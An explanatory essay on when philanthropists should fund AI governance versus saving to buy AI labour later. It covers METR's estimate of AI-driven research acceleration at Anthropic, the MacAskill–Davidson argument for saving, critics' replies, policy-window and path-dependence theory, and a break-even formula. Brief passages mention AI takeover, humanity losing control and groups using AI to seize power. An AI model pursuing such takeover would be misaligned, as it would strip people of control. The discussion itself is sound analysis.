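# AI governance opportunities that money saved for later cannot buy

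## The choice between funding governance now and saving for AI labour

AI governance work aims to change the rules, standards or norms under which companies build artificial intelligence. It includes researching policy, drafting bills, lobbying, campaigning in elections, serving on committees that write technical standards, talking with AI companies about their own safety rules, and trying to shift public opinion. Charitable donors fund much of the governance work aimed at AI safety, which means preventing catastrophic harm from advanced systems. In 2026 they argued publicly about when to fund it.

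Philanthropists have long debated whether to give now or to invest and give later. AI changes that debate because many donors who care about AI safety expect that, within a few years, AI systems will do much of the intellectual work charities now hire people to do. A donor who expects this can pay for human work today, or invest the money in shares and buy AI labour later.

The saver hopes to buy automated research labour, meaning AI systems that do research and analysis people now do for pay. Companies sell it as computing time and charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Some prices are already very low. In *AI #181*, an August 2026 issue of a weekly newsletter on AI, Mowshowitz gave the peak-hours price of a new Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as $0.44 per million tokens read and $1.32 per million written. A million tokens is several books' worth of text. So the saver is mostly waiting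 for better systems, ones that can carry a research project from the question to the finished answer without a person steering them. With such systems, a charity could also start a hundred copies in an afternoon instead of having to find a hundred more analysts, persuade them to leave other jobs, and manage them.

Savers plan to spend during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities advance far faster than before. Saving until then makes sense if the money grows by more than its leverage shrinks, where leverage is the change in outcomes that one extra dollar buys at a given time.

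### Who holds the money

Two grantmakers, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, supply most of the money for AI safety today. People and institutions that AI has made rich hold far larger sums. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records a July 2026 conversation between Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. Berger put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors connected with Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion, roughly half of it with the foundation. If the holders spent about 10% a year, which Berger thought a reasonable guess, they would spend $40 billion a year, or five times as much as the Gates Foundation. Both dollar figures depend on the valuations of two volatile companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

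Reich thought the guess could be much too high. Giving rates among the wealthy have tended to stay at 1% or 1.5% a year, and financial advisers are steering newly rich Anthropic employees towards donor-advised funds. These accounts give donors the full tax relief immediately but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Berger answered that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich pointed out that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual funds, and that some accounts sit untouched for a lifetime. Much of the new money may therefore be saved because its owners are young and busy, without any of them having weighed the case for saving.

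Reich also recognised that the guess could be too low. People who expect AI to bring material abundance within ten or twenty years should expect fewer causes to need charity afterwards, so by their own reasoning they should give before then.

Only part of the $400 billion will go to AI safety. One estimate from spring 2026 put that part at almost $100 billion, most of it from Anthropic, and another put it at about $40 billion. AI safety nonprofits were then spending about $1 billion a year, perhaps rising to $2 billion by the time Anthropic's shareholders can sell freely. This gap between the money available and yearly spending is the main reason to consider saving. At $1 billion a year, $100 billion would last a century even if it earned no return. Giving more to the same organisations would not close the gap, since the best projects already have funders. According to the analysis behind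 the higher estimate, the next dollar given to an AI safety nonprofit does several times less good than the average dollar, and doubling yearly spending would roughly halve the next dollar's effect again.

Much of this wealth was also not immediately available. Transformer's *Think people hate AI now wait until it takes their jobs* reported that Anthropic planned to list its shares in late September or early October 2026 and could raise more than $100 billion. Staff, founders and early investors probably have to wait six months after a listing before they can sell freely, so until spring 2027 at the earliest. Some donors therefore cannot choose between giving and saving in 2026 unless they borrow against their shares, while donors with cash can give before the others are able to.

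The work a donation can fund depends on its legal form and its source. In the United States, gifts to ordinary charities are tax-deductible, but the law limits how much those charities may lobby. Advocacy organisations of another legal type can lobby without that limit, but gifts to them aren't deductible. Most existing AI safety money is the deductible kind. An organisation that inspects AI companies also loses credibility if it depends on money from those companies or their foundations, so a donor without ties to the industry can fund some governance work that the richest new donors can't.

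### The automation of AI research by late 2026

The saver's plan depends on when automated research labour becomes good enough, and the best evidence for that comes from inside one company. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can check the conclusions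 only in part.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and Bot Mutiny reports that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the evaluators.

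The estimate varies considerably with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

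The share of the speed-up that comes from AI is even less certain. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with other causes playing a larger role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. That is a large contribution, but it is still well short of AI doing the research by itself.

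METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this finding on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz (2026) regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding still surprised some specialists, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

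The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend is extended too far to base a budget on, but it suggests that an intelligence explosion could come soon enough to matter to donors deciding now. Savers may be able to buy AI labour sooner, but their investments would have less time to grow first.

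These results may not carry over to governance, because much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and building a coalition behind a bill is a different kind of task. Donors need separate evidence of how well AI does governance work. They may also be unable to buy access to the best models. Peter Wildeford, another commentator in Mowshowitz's account, observed that AI companies hold models stronger than the public ones and run them with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders use. Donors can buy only what the companies choose to sell, so anyone saving to have the most capable AI models of 2028 do research is betting that companies will sell access to them.

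### The case for saving

In the summer of 2026, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued for waiting in a Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* MacAskill is a philosopher, and Davidson has written on how fast AI might take off. Both work at Forethought, and they presented their ideas as early-stage research. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because markets do not seem to have priced it in. They conclude that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, not before it.

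Money has to gain about 115% a year to grow tenfold in three years, and about 364% a year to grow a hundredfold. Over five years, the rates are about 58% and 151%. The lower end of this range resembles what the most successful AI investments have returned in a good stretch. The upper end would require a good stretch to continue almost without pause, and the sooner the explosion arrives, the higher the yearly rate has to be.

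The case for saving rests partly on investment returns and partly on what money can do once AI fully substitutes for human labour. The shortage of good staff, which now makes organisations hard to scale, would disappear. Cheap AI labour would also shift relative prices throughout the economy, and MacAskill and Davidson expect a period in which anyone who adapts faster than large institutions can find philanthropic bargains. A donor could direct AI researchers to chosen subjects and so influence which kinds of knowledge arrive first. On this view, the arrival of human-level AI is a poor deadline for spending, since some of the best opportunities come just after it.

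Forethought's notes to the episode list the subjects the two have in mind: defence against biological attack, information security, AI interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), and neglected armchair fields such as population ethics and social choice theory. The list does not include legislation or elections. This matters because everything on it is research, and many workers can pursue different research leads at once, whereas passing a law requires votes from legislators who meet on particular days. One can fully accept the case for saving as it applies to biodefence research and still doubt that it covers a campaign for a bill.

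MacAskill and Davidson themselves think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This is presumably because someone with $50,000 can spend all of it on the best grant available, while someone with $10 billion soon runs out of good grants and has to compare saving with funding mediocre projects.

The larger exception is spending that makes later giving possible. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from Manifund, which channels donations to new projects, quotes MacAskill as dividing philanthropy into three categories: what the donor would have supported anyway, investment for later giving, and spending now that lets the donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best. He also accepts that there are opportunities worth taking today, on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

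The two speakers on the podcast raise several worries. New money may crowd out the saver's, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities. Spending too much too fast can attract grifters or distort a field. A donor's values may also drift during the wait, and as a remedy they discuss handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution binds it to the original purpose. MacAskill's deepest doubt is that the entire line of reasoning might fail if scaling up philanthropy depends on serial real-world learning that no amount of cognitive labour can speed up.

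In serial learning, each step has to wait for the outcome of the one before. For example, a funder who backs a campaign has to see whether the legislature acts before knowing whether to back another like it. Ten thousand AI analysts can model the vote, but they still have to wait for the result. Governance work involves more of this waiting than interpretability research or moral philosophy does, so MacAskill's doubt applies most strongly to governance spending, which his examples leave out.

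### The replies

In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of a current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's own estimate was 30 to 50%. Neither estimate comes from a model. If everyone holding AI safety money followed the same advice from 2027 to 2029, a $100 billion pool would give away about $1.7 billion a year at 5%, and $10 billion to $17 billion a year at 30 to 50%, ignoring investment growth. For a $40 billion pool, the figures would be about $0.7 billion and $4 billion to $7 billion.

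The field currently spends about $1 billion a year, so MacAskill is proposing less hoarding than the headline suggests. On the larger estimate of the pool, his 5% would exceed current spending. Manifund's range would require the field to absorb at least ten times its present budget almost at once. Manifund's reply briefly suggests how to do this. It points to the $20 billion it expected campaigns to spend on the 2026 election, proposes $100 million for its own regranting programme, and adds, apparently as a joke, buying a college. Of these, only politics could plainly absorb billions, though that doesn't mean the extra money would change anything.

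Manifund's arguments about timing are stronger. Future donors already hold AI shares, so their giving will grow along with the saver's investments, and a saver who gets ten times richer may make up a smaller share of total giving than before. A person can therefore expect very high returns and still want to spend early. Organisations also need calendar time to work out their purpose and earn outsiders' trust. Donors need time to learn from the results of earlier grants, and Manifund doubts that anyone can move quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones and do it well. These points restate MacAskill's worry about serial learning more confidently. They also blur his categories, because an ordinary grant to a young policy group belongs with the spending he rates most highly if it builds an organisation that can use ten times the money in 2029. Much of the gap between 5% and 50% may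 depend on how many current grants do this, which neither side has counted.

MacAskill suggests that a donor might let an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues what its users intend, run a foundation. Manifund also objects to this idea, because waiting until AI is that capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds to Manifund like letting AI take over. It would rather spend while people still have some power over events. The objection is strongest for governance, which works through human institutions, because no amount of money can influence AI through institutions that have lost control of it.

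In the comments below Manifund's reply, a reader who owned AI shares and liked them objected to treating their gains as known in advance. If the profit were that obvious, the reader argued, many more people would already have bought. This seems right as far as it goes. A possible hundredfold gain is a reason to hold some AI shares, but a poor reason to plan as though the gain had happened. Manifund's side did not rely on this objection, however. It accepted that the gains would be great and answered that philanthropic giving would grow by much more.

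Mowshowitz argues that a donor who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend down as fast as possible to make it go well, because later money will arrive in one of two situations. Either humanity will be dead or will have already lost, or things will be going well, in which case funding will be abundant and the moments of highest leverage will have passed. Investing in AI in the meantime also speeds up what the donor fears. Mowshowitz allows some hedging across different futures and does not object to people saving for their own use.

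This argument leaves out the case that MacAskill and Davidson care about, a period during the explosion when the outcome is still open and a donor can buy enormous amounts of useful work. If that period exists and lasts long enough for donors to act, money spent then has an outsized effect. If it lasts a few weeks, or if only AI companies and governments can act in it, Mowshowitz is right. METR's findings don't establish how long it would last.

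Carol N (2026), who posted the reply on Manifund's behalf, explained the disagreement differently in a discussion beneath it. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some possible futures are enormously better than others, so steering towards the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. Someone who holds that view worries relatively less about catastrophe before the explosion, and may see clearer ways to influence the long run once it has begun. Mowshowitz puts survival first, so the two could agree on investment returns and the price of AI labour and still give opposite advice. Their difference in aims divides them less clearly on governance, since a law passed in 2027 might serve either aim, by preventing a disaster or by settling who has a say in what follows.

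In the same discussion, a commenter, Denkenberger, raised work with long lead times, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger argued that the risks of nuclear war and pandemics rise as human-level AI approaches, so these preparations have to be finished before it arrives. Governance work also has lead times. Advocates may need years to earn legislators' trust, and someone who enters the field today needs months or longer to become very useful, so money spent on this work in 2029 would only get it started.

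The dispute is more about particular opportunities than about saving in general. Research on population ethics can wait until AI labour makes it cheaper, but a donor who wants to influence a bill has to act before the vote. If the donor misses that vote, the next attempt may be harder because opponents have organised, or easier because the public is more worried and the sponsors have learned what to change. Elections recur, legislatures amend laws they have passed, and people who raise money by appealing to urgency have an interest in presenting every deadline as the last. The case for spending now therefore depends on governance opportunities losing value faster than savings gain it, which may be true of some governance work and false of the rest.

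## Telling an opportunity that closes from one that returns

A donor thinking of saving should first ask whether the opportunity will still exist when the savings are ready to spend. Let A be the date from which the donor can buy AI labour good enough for the job, L the time the work will take with AI's help, and D the date of the decision the donor wants to influence. Work paid for with savings can be finished in time only if A + L ≤ D.

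Suppose a treaty conference will make the decision in July 2030, and good enough AI labour goes on sale in January 2029 but still needs two years to do the work. A donor who saves money to buy that labour will get the work six months after the conference, while one who hires people in January 2027 gives them three and a half years before it.

If the saver would miss a decision, it matters whether a similar one will follow while the outcome is still open. This gives four kinds of opportunity:

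- Some close for good, because no later decision would do the same job in time.
- Some recur, because another decision of the same sort will come round early enough to matter.
- Some stay open but get dearer, because no single decision ends them and each year the same change costs more.
- Some have yet to open, because the technology or the institution they concern doesn't exist yet.

Work that gets cheaper every year needs no sorting, since it can plainly wait.

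Whether an opportunity closes or returns depends partly on the donor's forecast. If officials review a regulation every ten years, a donor who misses one review can normally try to influence the next. For a donor who expects AI to transform government within five years, the next review comes too late, so the opportunity closes for good with the current one. Two donors with different forecasts can therefore reasonably classify the same opportunity differently.

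### When a problem cannot wait for later AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts of what cannot wait, although MacAskill is a leading advocate of saving. It responds to a sceptic who would postpone everything except alignment. The sceptic argues that most of the hard problems will arise only after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On this view, if the superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them.

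MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand today helps only until AI can do the searching, because AI will then find far more than the earlier effort did. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology and technology that shapes human preferences until later, because they expect both to arrive late in the intelligence explosion. They still want a few people to become experts in these areas now.

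They then set out the conditions under which waiting for superintelligence fails. A saver needs to wait only for automated research labour, which should come sooner. That leaves fewer problems that arrive before the help does, but the help will also be weaker.

A problem may arrive before AI can manage it. AI might damage public reasoning before anyone can use AI to limit the damage. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. Nobody could then use a later, more powerful AI to restore the balance of power, because the group would control that AI too. People can sometimes delay a problem that threatens to come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or unless the probes have wide approval, so that society can first use superintelligence to think about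 how to govern space.

Precedents can close an opportunity long before the problem itself appears. States are now setting norms and laws on autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected states to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty, has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, which shows that a rule can outlive the conditions its drafters knew. But this is one example, and lasting treaties are easier to remember than ones that collapsed, so such durability may not be usual. A similar rule also might not survive a rush for resources that had suddenly become valuable.

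Institutions can also need years of preparation that AI would not shorten much. Treaties take time to negotiate, agencies take time to set up, and officials need time to learn an unfamiliar field. This preparation is the part of L in the formula above that stays long however good AI becomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example from the Covid pandemic. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice, a period that faster lab work would not have shortened.

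The same reasoning applies to the people in charge. Political terms usually last years, company chiefs often stay about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or longer. An official who starts a five-year term in 2027 will still be in office in 2031, however capable AI is by then. Appointments normally recur, but after the last one before an intelligence explosion, donors have no further chance to influence who is in charge when it begins. To use this opportunity, donors also have to judge who will act responsibly under pressures nobody has yet faced, and MacAskill and Moorhouse offer no method for doing so.

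The most unusual condition MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, the winner will control everything, and the weaker country has a 20% chance of winning. They argue that the weaker country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so it would agree in advance to share. The country's average share is the same either way, so the argument holds only if each extra share is worth less to the country than the one before.

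The square root of a country's share is a simple way to represent that. On this measure, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45 to the weaker country, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. For the stronger country, a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.8. Both gain by signing before the race ends. Afterwards the winner has no reason to share, because keeping everything is worth 1 and even an 80% share is worth only about 0.89.

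Overconfidence can prevent the deal. If the stronger country puts its chance of winning at 90% and the weaker one puts its own at 50%, they will demand shares of at least 81% and 25%, which total more than 100%. The agreement must also bind a winner who will be powerful enough to ignore it. Binding the winner is the weakest step in the argument, because MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible in principle.

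An opportunity to agree on limits to power can also be domestic and need no treaty. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who could gain that control, those people will resist the limits. This kind of opportunity has no fixed closing date, because it fades as the likely winners become known.

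MacAskill and Moorhouse add work that makes later AI more useful. Governments can change purchasing and privacy rules that would keep officials from using advanced systems at a critical moment. Researchers can collect specialised data or prepare well-defined questions so that AI helps a few months sooner. Early work on how AI advisers should behave and who may use them could also carry over to much stronger systems. Spending on this work fits a plan to save, because it increases what the saved money will buy.

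The conditions are plausible, but they rest on argument and a few examples. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't count how often early norms last or how often a missed chance returns. Political scientists have studied both questions in other fields.

### How a policy window opens and shuts

The standard account of political timing comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream is the set of issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream is the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government develop. The political stream is the conditions, such as the national mood, that affect which issues get taken up. A policy window is an opportunity, often brief, to join the three streams.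 Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" spend time, energy and money on joining them, by persuading others that their preferred solution fits a problem already getting attention.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea that the streams flow separately to a 1972 theory of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers often exist independently and combine unpredictably. On this view, a solution often exists before there is demand for it. It may have to, because attention can move to another problem before anyone has time to develop a proposal from scratch.

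Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists what opens and closes a policy window in Kingdon's account. A window can open when a new problem appears, when people define an old one differently, when the government or parliament changes, or when the national mood shifts. It closes when the problem seems solved, when people decide the effort is going nowhere, when the crisis passes, when a key person leaves, or when no single proposal emerges. A donor can do most about the lack of a proposal, by paying for one in advance. A weak law can hurt campaigners by making the problem seem solved, which closes the window.

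Kingdon compared a policy window to the launch window of a space flight. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes a 2008 description of the comparison, in which a mission that misses its window has to wait until the alignment is right again. Kingdon's windows therefore recur by default. Their timing is harder to predict than a planetary alignment, though, because a donor can foresee a scheduled election but not a scandal or a disaster. A window that will probably return in six to fifteen years is also of little use to a donor who thinks the outcome will be settled in five.

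The theory is better at explaining the past than at forecasting. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, but they quote a 2016 review which found that researchers used the same terms but defined them differently. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply the theory superficially. A researcher who starts from a law that passed can always find a window that preceded it. Donors have to decide before they know whether a law will pass, so the theory gives them a good reason to have proposals ready but little help to predict when the next window will open.

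### Why an opportunity can stay open and get dearer

Kingdon's theory mainly concerns how an issue gets taken up. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) examines whether anyone can change the resulting policy later. It focuses on processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely and the path harder to leave.

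He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, but each draw changes the mix less as the urn fills, so the early draws matter most.

The urn also shows how an opportunity can stay open but become harder to use. On average, the final share of red equals the present share. Adding one red ball at the start raises that average from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, adding one red ball raises the average by only half a percentage point, and raising it to two-thirds takes 50 balls, fifty times as many as at the start. Early action doesn't guarantee success, because even with the extra red ball at the start, black ends up in the majority a quarter of the time.

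Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. Starting something is expensive, so people stick with what they have already paid for. They also get better at it with practice, benefit when others do the same thing, and try to back whatever they expect others to choose. Economists dispute how often an inferior technology has won in this way, but Pierson argues that the effects are stronger in politics. Companies and officials develop skills and relationships around a law that would lose value if the law changed.

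Politics corrects its mistakes less readily than markets do. A failing agency has no rival ready to take over its work, and voters often can't tell which part of a policy went wrong. Elected politicians also care most about the next few years. In 1981, for example, President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on pension problems that would fall to someone else in 2010. Lawmakers may also make laws hard to undo because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

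As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's study of large American voluntary associations. Skocpol found 58 that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Twenty-six were still above the threshold in the late 1990s, including ten of the 40 founded before 1900. These figures show that organisations can last once they have become large. But they exclude every group that tried and failed to become that large, so they are weak evidence about the odds facing a new advocacy group.

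Pierson argues that change continues within bounds until something overwhelms whatever was keeping the arrangement in place. Governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain did with metric measures, but that worked partly because switching was easy. An intelligence explosion might be the kind of shock that breaks old arrangements. If so, an early rule that a donor pays for may not last into the period that matters most.

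Lawmakers can usually amend a law, so in principle most opportunities to shape legislation return. If Pierson is right, many of them also become harder to use, because each revision has to overcome the interests that have grown up around the last version. A donor therefore needs to know both when a law will next be revised and how much of the original choice will be open for discussion then.

### Acting early without knowing enough

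Acting early has its own drawback. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that early on, people could control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are plain, control is slow and costly. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, describes it as a trade-off between knowing a technology's effects and being able to influence it easily.

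Advocates of spending now tend to stress that control gets harder with time. But there is also a case for saving, since people write early rules when they know least, and the forces that make a good early rule last will preserve a bad one too.

Suppose a donor thinks a proposed rule has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If nobody can change the rule, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units. Now suppose a review lets lawmakers drop a harmful rule halfway through its life. The expected harm falls to 0.2 units, and the rule's expected value rises to 0.4. But opponents could also use the review to drop a good rule. If they would succeed half the time, the expected value falls to 0.25, only 0.05 more than without a review.

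*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson 2016) compares Collingridge's dilemma with several decades of experience, mostly in environmental and safety regulation, and finds that control has worked better than the dilemma would suggest. Advocates of regulation often lose the first round or two, even when people understand the risk well, but their chances improve with time. As the polluting activity grows, its harm becomes harder to deny, and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Countries did clean up their cars, though they started only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road.

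This is probably the best historical evidence for waiting, because it describes opportunities that got easier to win. Parson's important condition is that nature must not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly while the rules catch up. People who worry about catastrophic AI doubt that the same condition holds for AI. The comparison with cars is more reassuring for harms that build up gradually and that people can repair.

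Parson also lists AI among the technologies with blurred boundaries, whose regulation has gone less well. Clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research failed because researchers could easily work around the definitions. For such technologies, Parson recommends that regulators act earlier and more broadly than they are used to, provided they can tighten, loosen or redirect the rules as they learn. Genus and Stirling describe similar remedies from Collingridge, who wanted societies to keep several technical options available and to prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, so that no single mistake would be too costly to correct.

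A donor who acts early can follow the same principle by supporting powers to gather information, trained staff, or a regulator's authority to revise its own rules. Detailed limits on a technology that nobody yet understands are riskier to support. The drawback of revisable rules is that companies with money and patience can lobby at every revision.

### A checklist and an invented case

Donors can put these ideas to work by asking what they would expect to observe if a claim about a closing window were true.

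| Question | Observation that would answer it | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone take this decision today? | A body with the authority to decide, and a technology concrete enough to define | Without both, the opportunity has yet to open |
| Which decision would end the opportunity? | A date in a law, treaty timetable or official calendar | Without a date, it may be getting dearer rather than closing |
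| When will the next similar decision come? | The gaps between the last few decisions of this kind | If the next one comes in time to matter, the opportunity recurs |
| How long will the work take even with AI's help? | The time that similar campaigns or institutions took, plus notice periods fixed by law | If A + L is later than D, saved money misses the decision |
| How hard would the choice be to reverse? | The votes an amendment needs, any review date, and how often lawmakers have amended similar rules | Frequent amendment is evidence against lock-in |
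| Who is adapting to the present arrangement? | Yearly numbers of staff hired and contracts signed on the strength of it | Fast growth means change is getting dearer |
| Does agreement depend on not knowing who will win? | Whether the likely winners still support limits on themselves | When they begin to object, the opportunity is closing |
| Does anyone know enough to choose well? | Whether experts who usually disagree name the same harm and the same remedy | If they don't, a revisable rule or more research is safer |
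| Has anyone called an earlier chance the last? | Old fundraising appeals, and what happened afterwards | If the chance came back, the new claim deserves less trust |

Suppose a country plans to set up an AI inspectorate. Parliament will vote on the founding law in June 2027, and in the autumn the government will appoint the first director to a six-year term. The law provides for a review in mid-2030. An advocacy group asks a donor for $2 million and calls this the last chance to get AI oversight right. The donor expects to be able to buy good AI labour from January 2029, thinks a campaign would still need a year after that, and believes the outcome will stay open until about 2031.

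The checklist breaks the request into parts. The director's appointment closes for good, because the next one comes in 2033. The inspectorate's reporting rules will come up again at the review, and work that starts in January 2029 would be ready by January 2030, six months before it. The review could also add a legal right to enter data centres, but by then companies will have signed contracts and designed buildings on the assumption that nobody will inspect them, so this opportunity stays open but becomes more expensive. The opportunity to set rules for letting AI systems carry out inspections has not opened yet, because no system can do the job. Much of the research on testing methods can wait and will probably get cheaper.

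The group also wants the law to specify the level of computing power above which a model needs inspection. Experts in the country disagree about the right figure, and some doubt that computing power is the right measure. The donor would do better to support a clause that lets the inspectorate set and change the threshold.

The donor then looks up the group's old appeals and finds that it also called a 2024 consultation the last chance. The government returned to the subject three years later, so the donor discounts the group's warning about the law as a whole. The appointment is still urgent, because the evidence for that is the length of the director's term, which doesn't depend on the group's word.

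On this forecast, the donor has reason to pay now for a search for qualified candidates and for work on the right of entry, and to hold back the rest. If the donor instead expected the outcome to be settled by the end of 2029, the 2030 review would come too late, and the chance to influence the reporting rules would close for good in June 2027. If the donor expected the outcome to stay open until 2036, the second director's appointment in 2033 would still matter, and the chance to fund even the most urgent part of the request would return.

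## A break-even rule for spending now

An opportunity that stays open but gets more expensive can still be worth waiting for if the donor's savings grow faster than its price. The break-even rule compares these growth rates and gives the condition under which a dollar spent now achieves as much as a dollar saved for later.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a dollar spent today on a piece of governance work achieves one unit of good. If the donor saves the dollar instead, what it achieves later depends on five quantities:

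- G is the growth of the invested money. If one dollar becomes three, G = 3.
- A is the fall in the cost of the same work. If AI halves the cost, A = 2.
- q is the chance that the opportunity still exists.
- d is the share of its value left when the work comes late.
- k is the rise in the price of influence as rivals enter. If the same influence costs twice as much, k = 2.

The dollar grows to G dollars, which buy G × A times as much work. The chance that the opportunity has gone multiplies the expected value by q, lateness multiplies it by d, and dearer influence divides it by k. So waiting wins when

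G × A × q × d ÷ k > 1

and spending now wins when the result is below 1. The timing test for closing opportunities is a special case. (In that test A stood for a date; here it is a multiplier.) If good AI labour comes too late for a decision and no similar decision follows, q is zero, and no investment return can make up for it.

A depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Take a project that costs $1 today. A fraction s of the cost, the substitution share, goes on work AI could do instead of people. If AI does that part at 1/a of the old price, the project costs (1 − s) + s/a, and

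A = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a).

With s = 0.5 and a = 100, the cost falls from $1 to 50.5 cents, so A is about 1.98. Even if AI were free, A would only reach 2, because the people would still cost 50 cents. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in computing, where the gain from speeding up part of a program is limited by the rest of the program. A saver's forecast of how cheap AI will become therefore matters much less than s. At a = 100, raising s to 0.9 increases A to about 9.2, and lowering s to 0.1 reduces A to 1.11.

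AI labour also gets cheaper for a donor's opponents. In a contest such as lobbying, both sides can then afford more analysis, so k rises along with A. If each side doubles its output and neither gains an advantage, A ÷ k is 1 and the saver gets no benefit from the cheaper labour. Research that nobody opposes, such as working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, still gets the full benefit.

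### How fast leverage has to fall

The term q × d ÷ k is the fraction of today's leverage that would remain after the wait if AI had made nothing cheaper. Spending now is better when this fraction is below 1 ÷ (G × A). The table gives that threshold for several values of G and s, with a = 100. The last column shows how much leverage would have to fall each year to reach the threshold in three years.

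| G | s | A | Spending now wins if surviving leverage is below | Yearly fall over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 9% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 25% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 45% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 51% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 90% | 3% |

The higher the return a donor expects on savings, the faster leverage has to fall to justify spending now. If savings would grow tenfold in three years, funding work now that AI could half do makes sense only if leverage falls by almost two-thirds every year. A vote that closes the opportunity can cause a drop that steep, but the slow hardening of interests around a law probably can't. If savings only double, a much slower decline is enough, especially for work that people have to do themselves.

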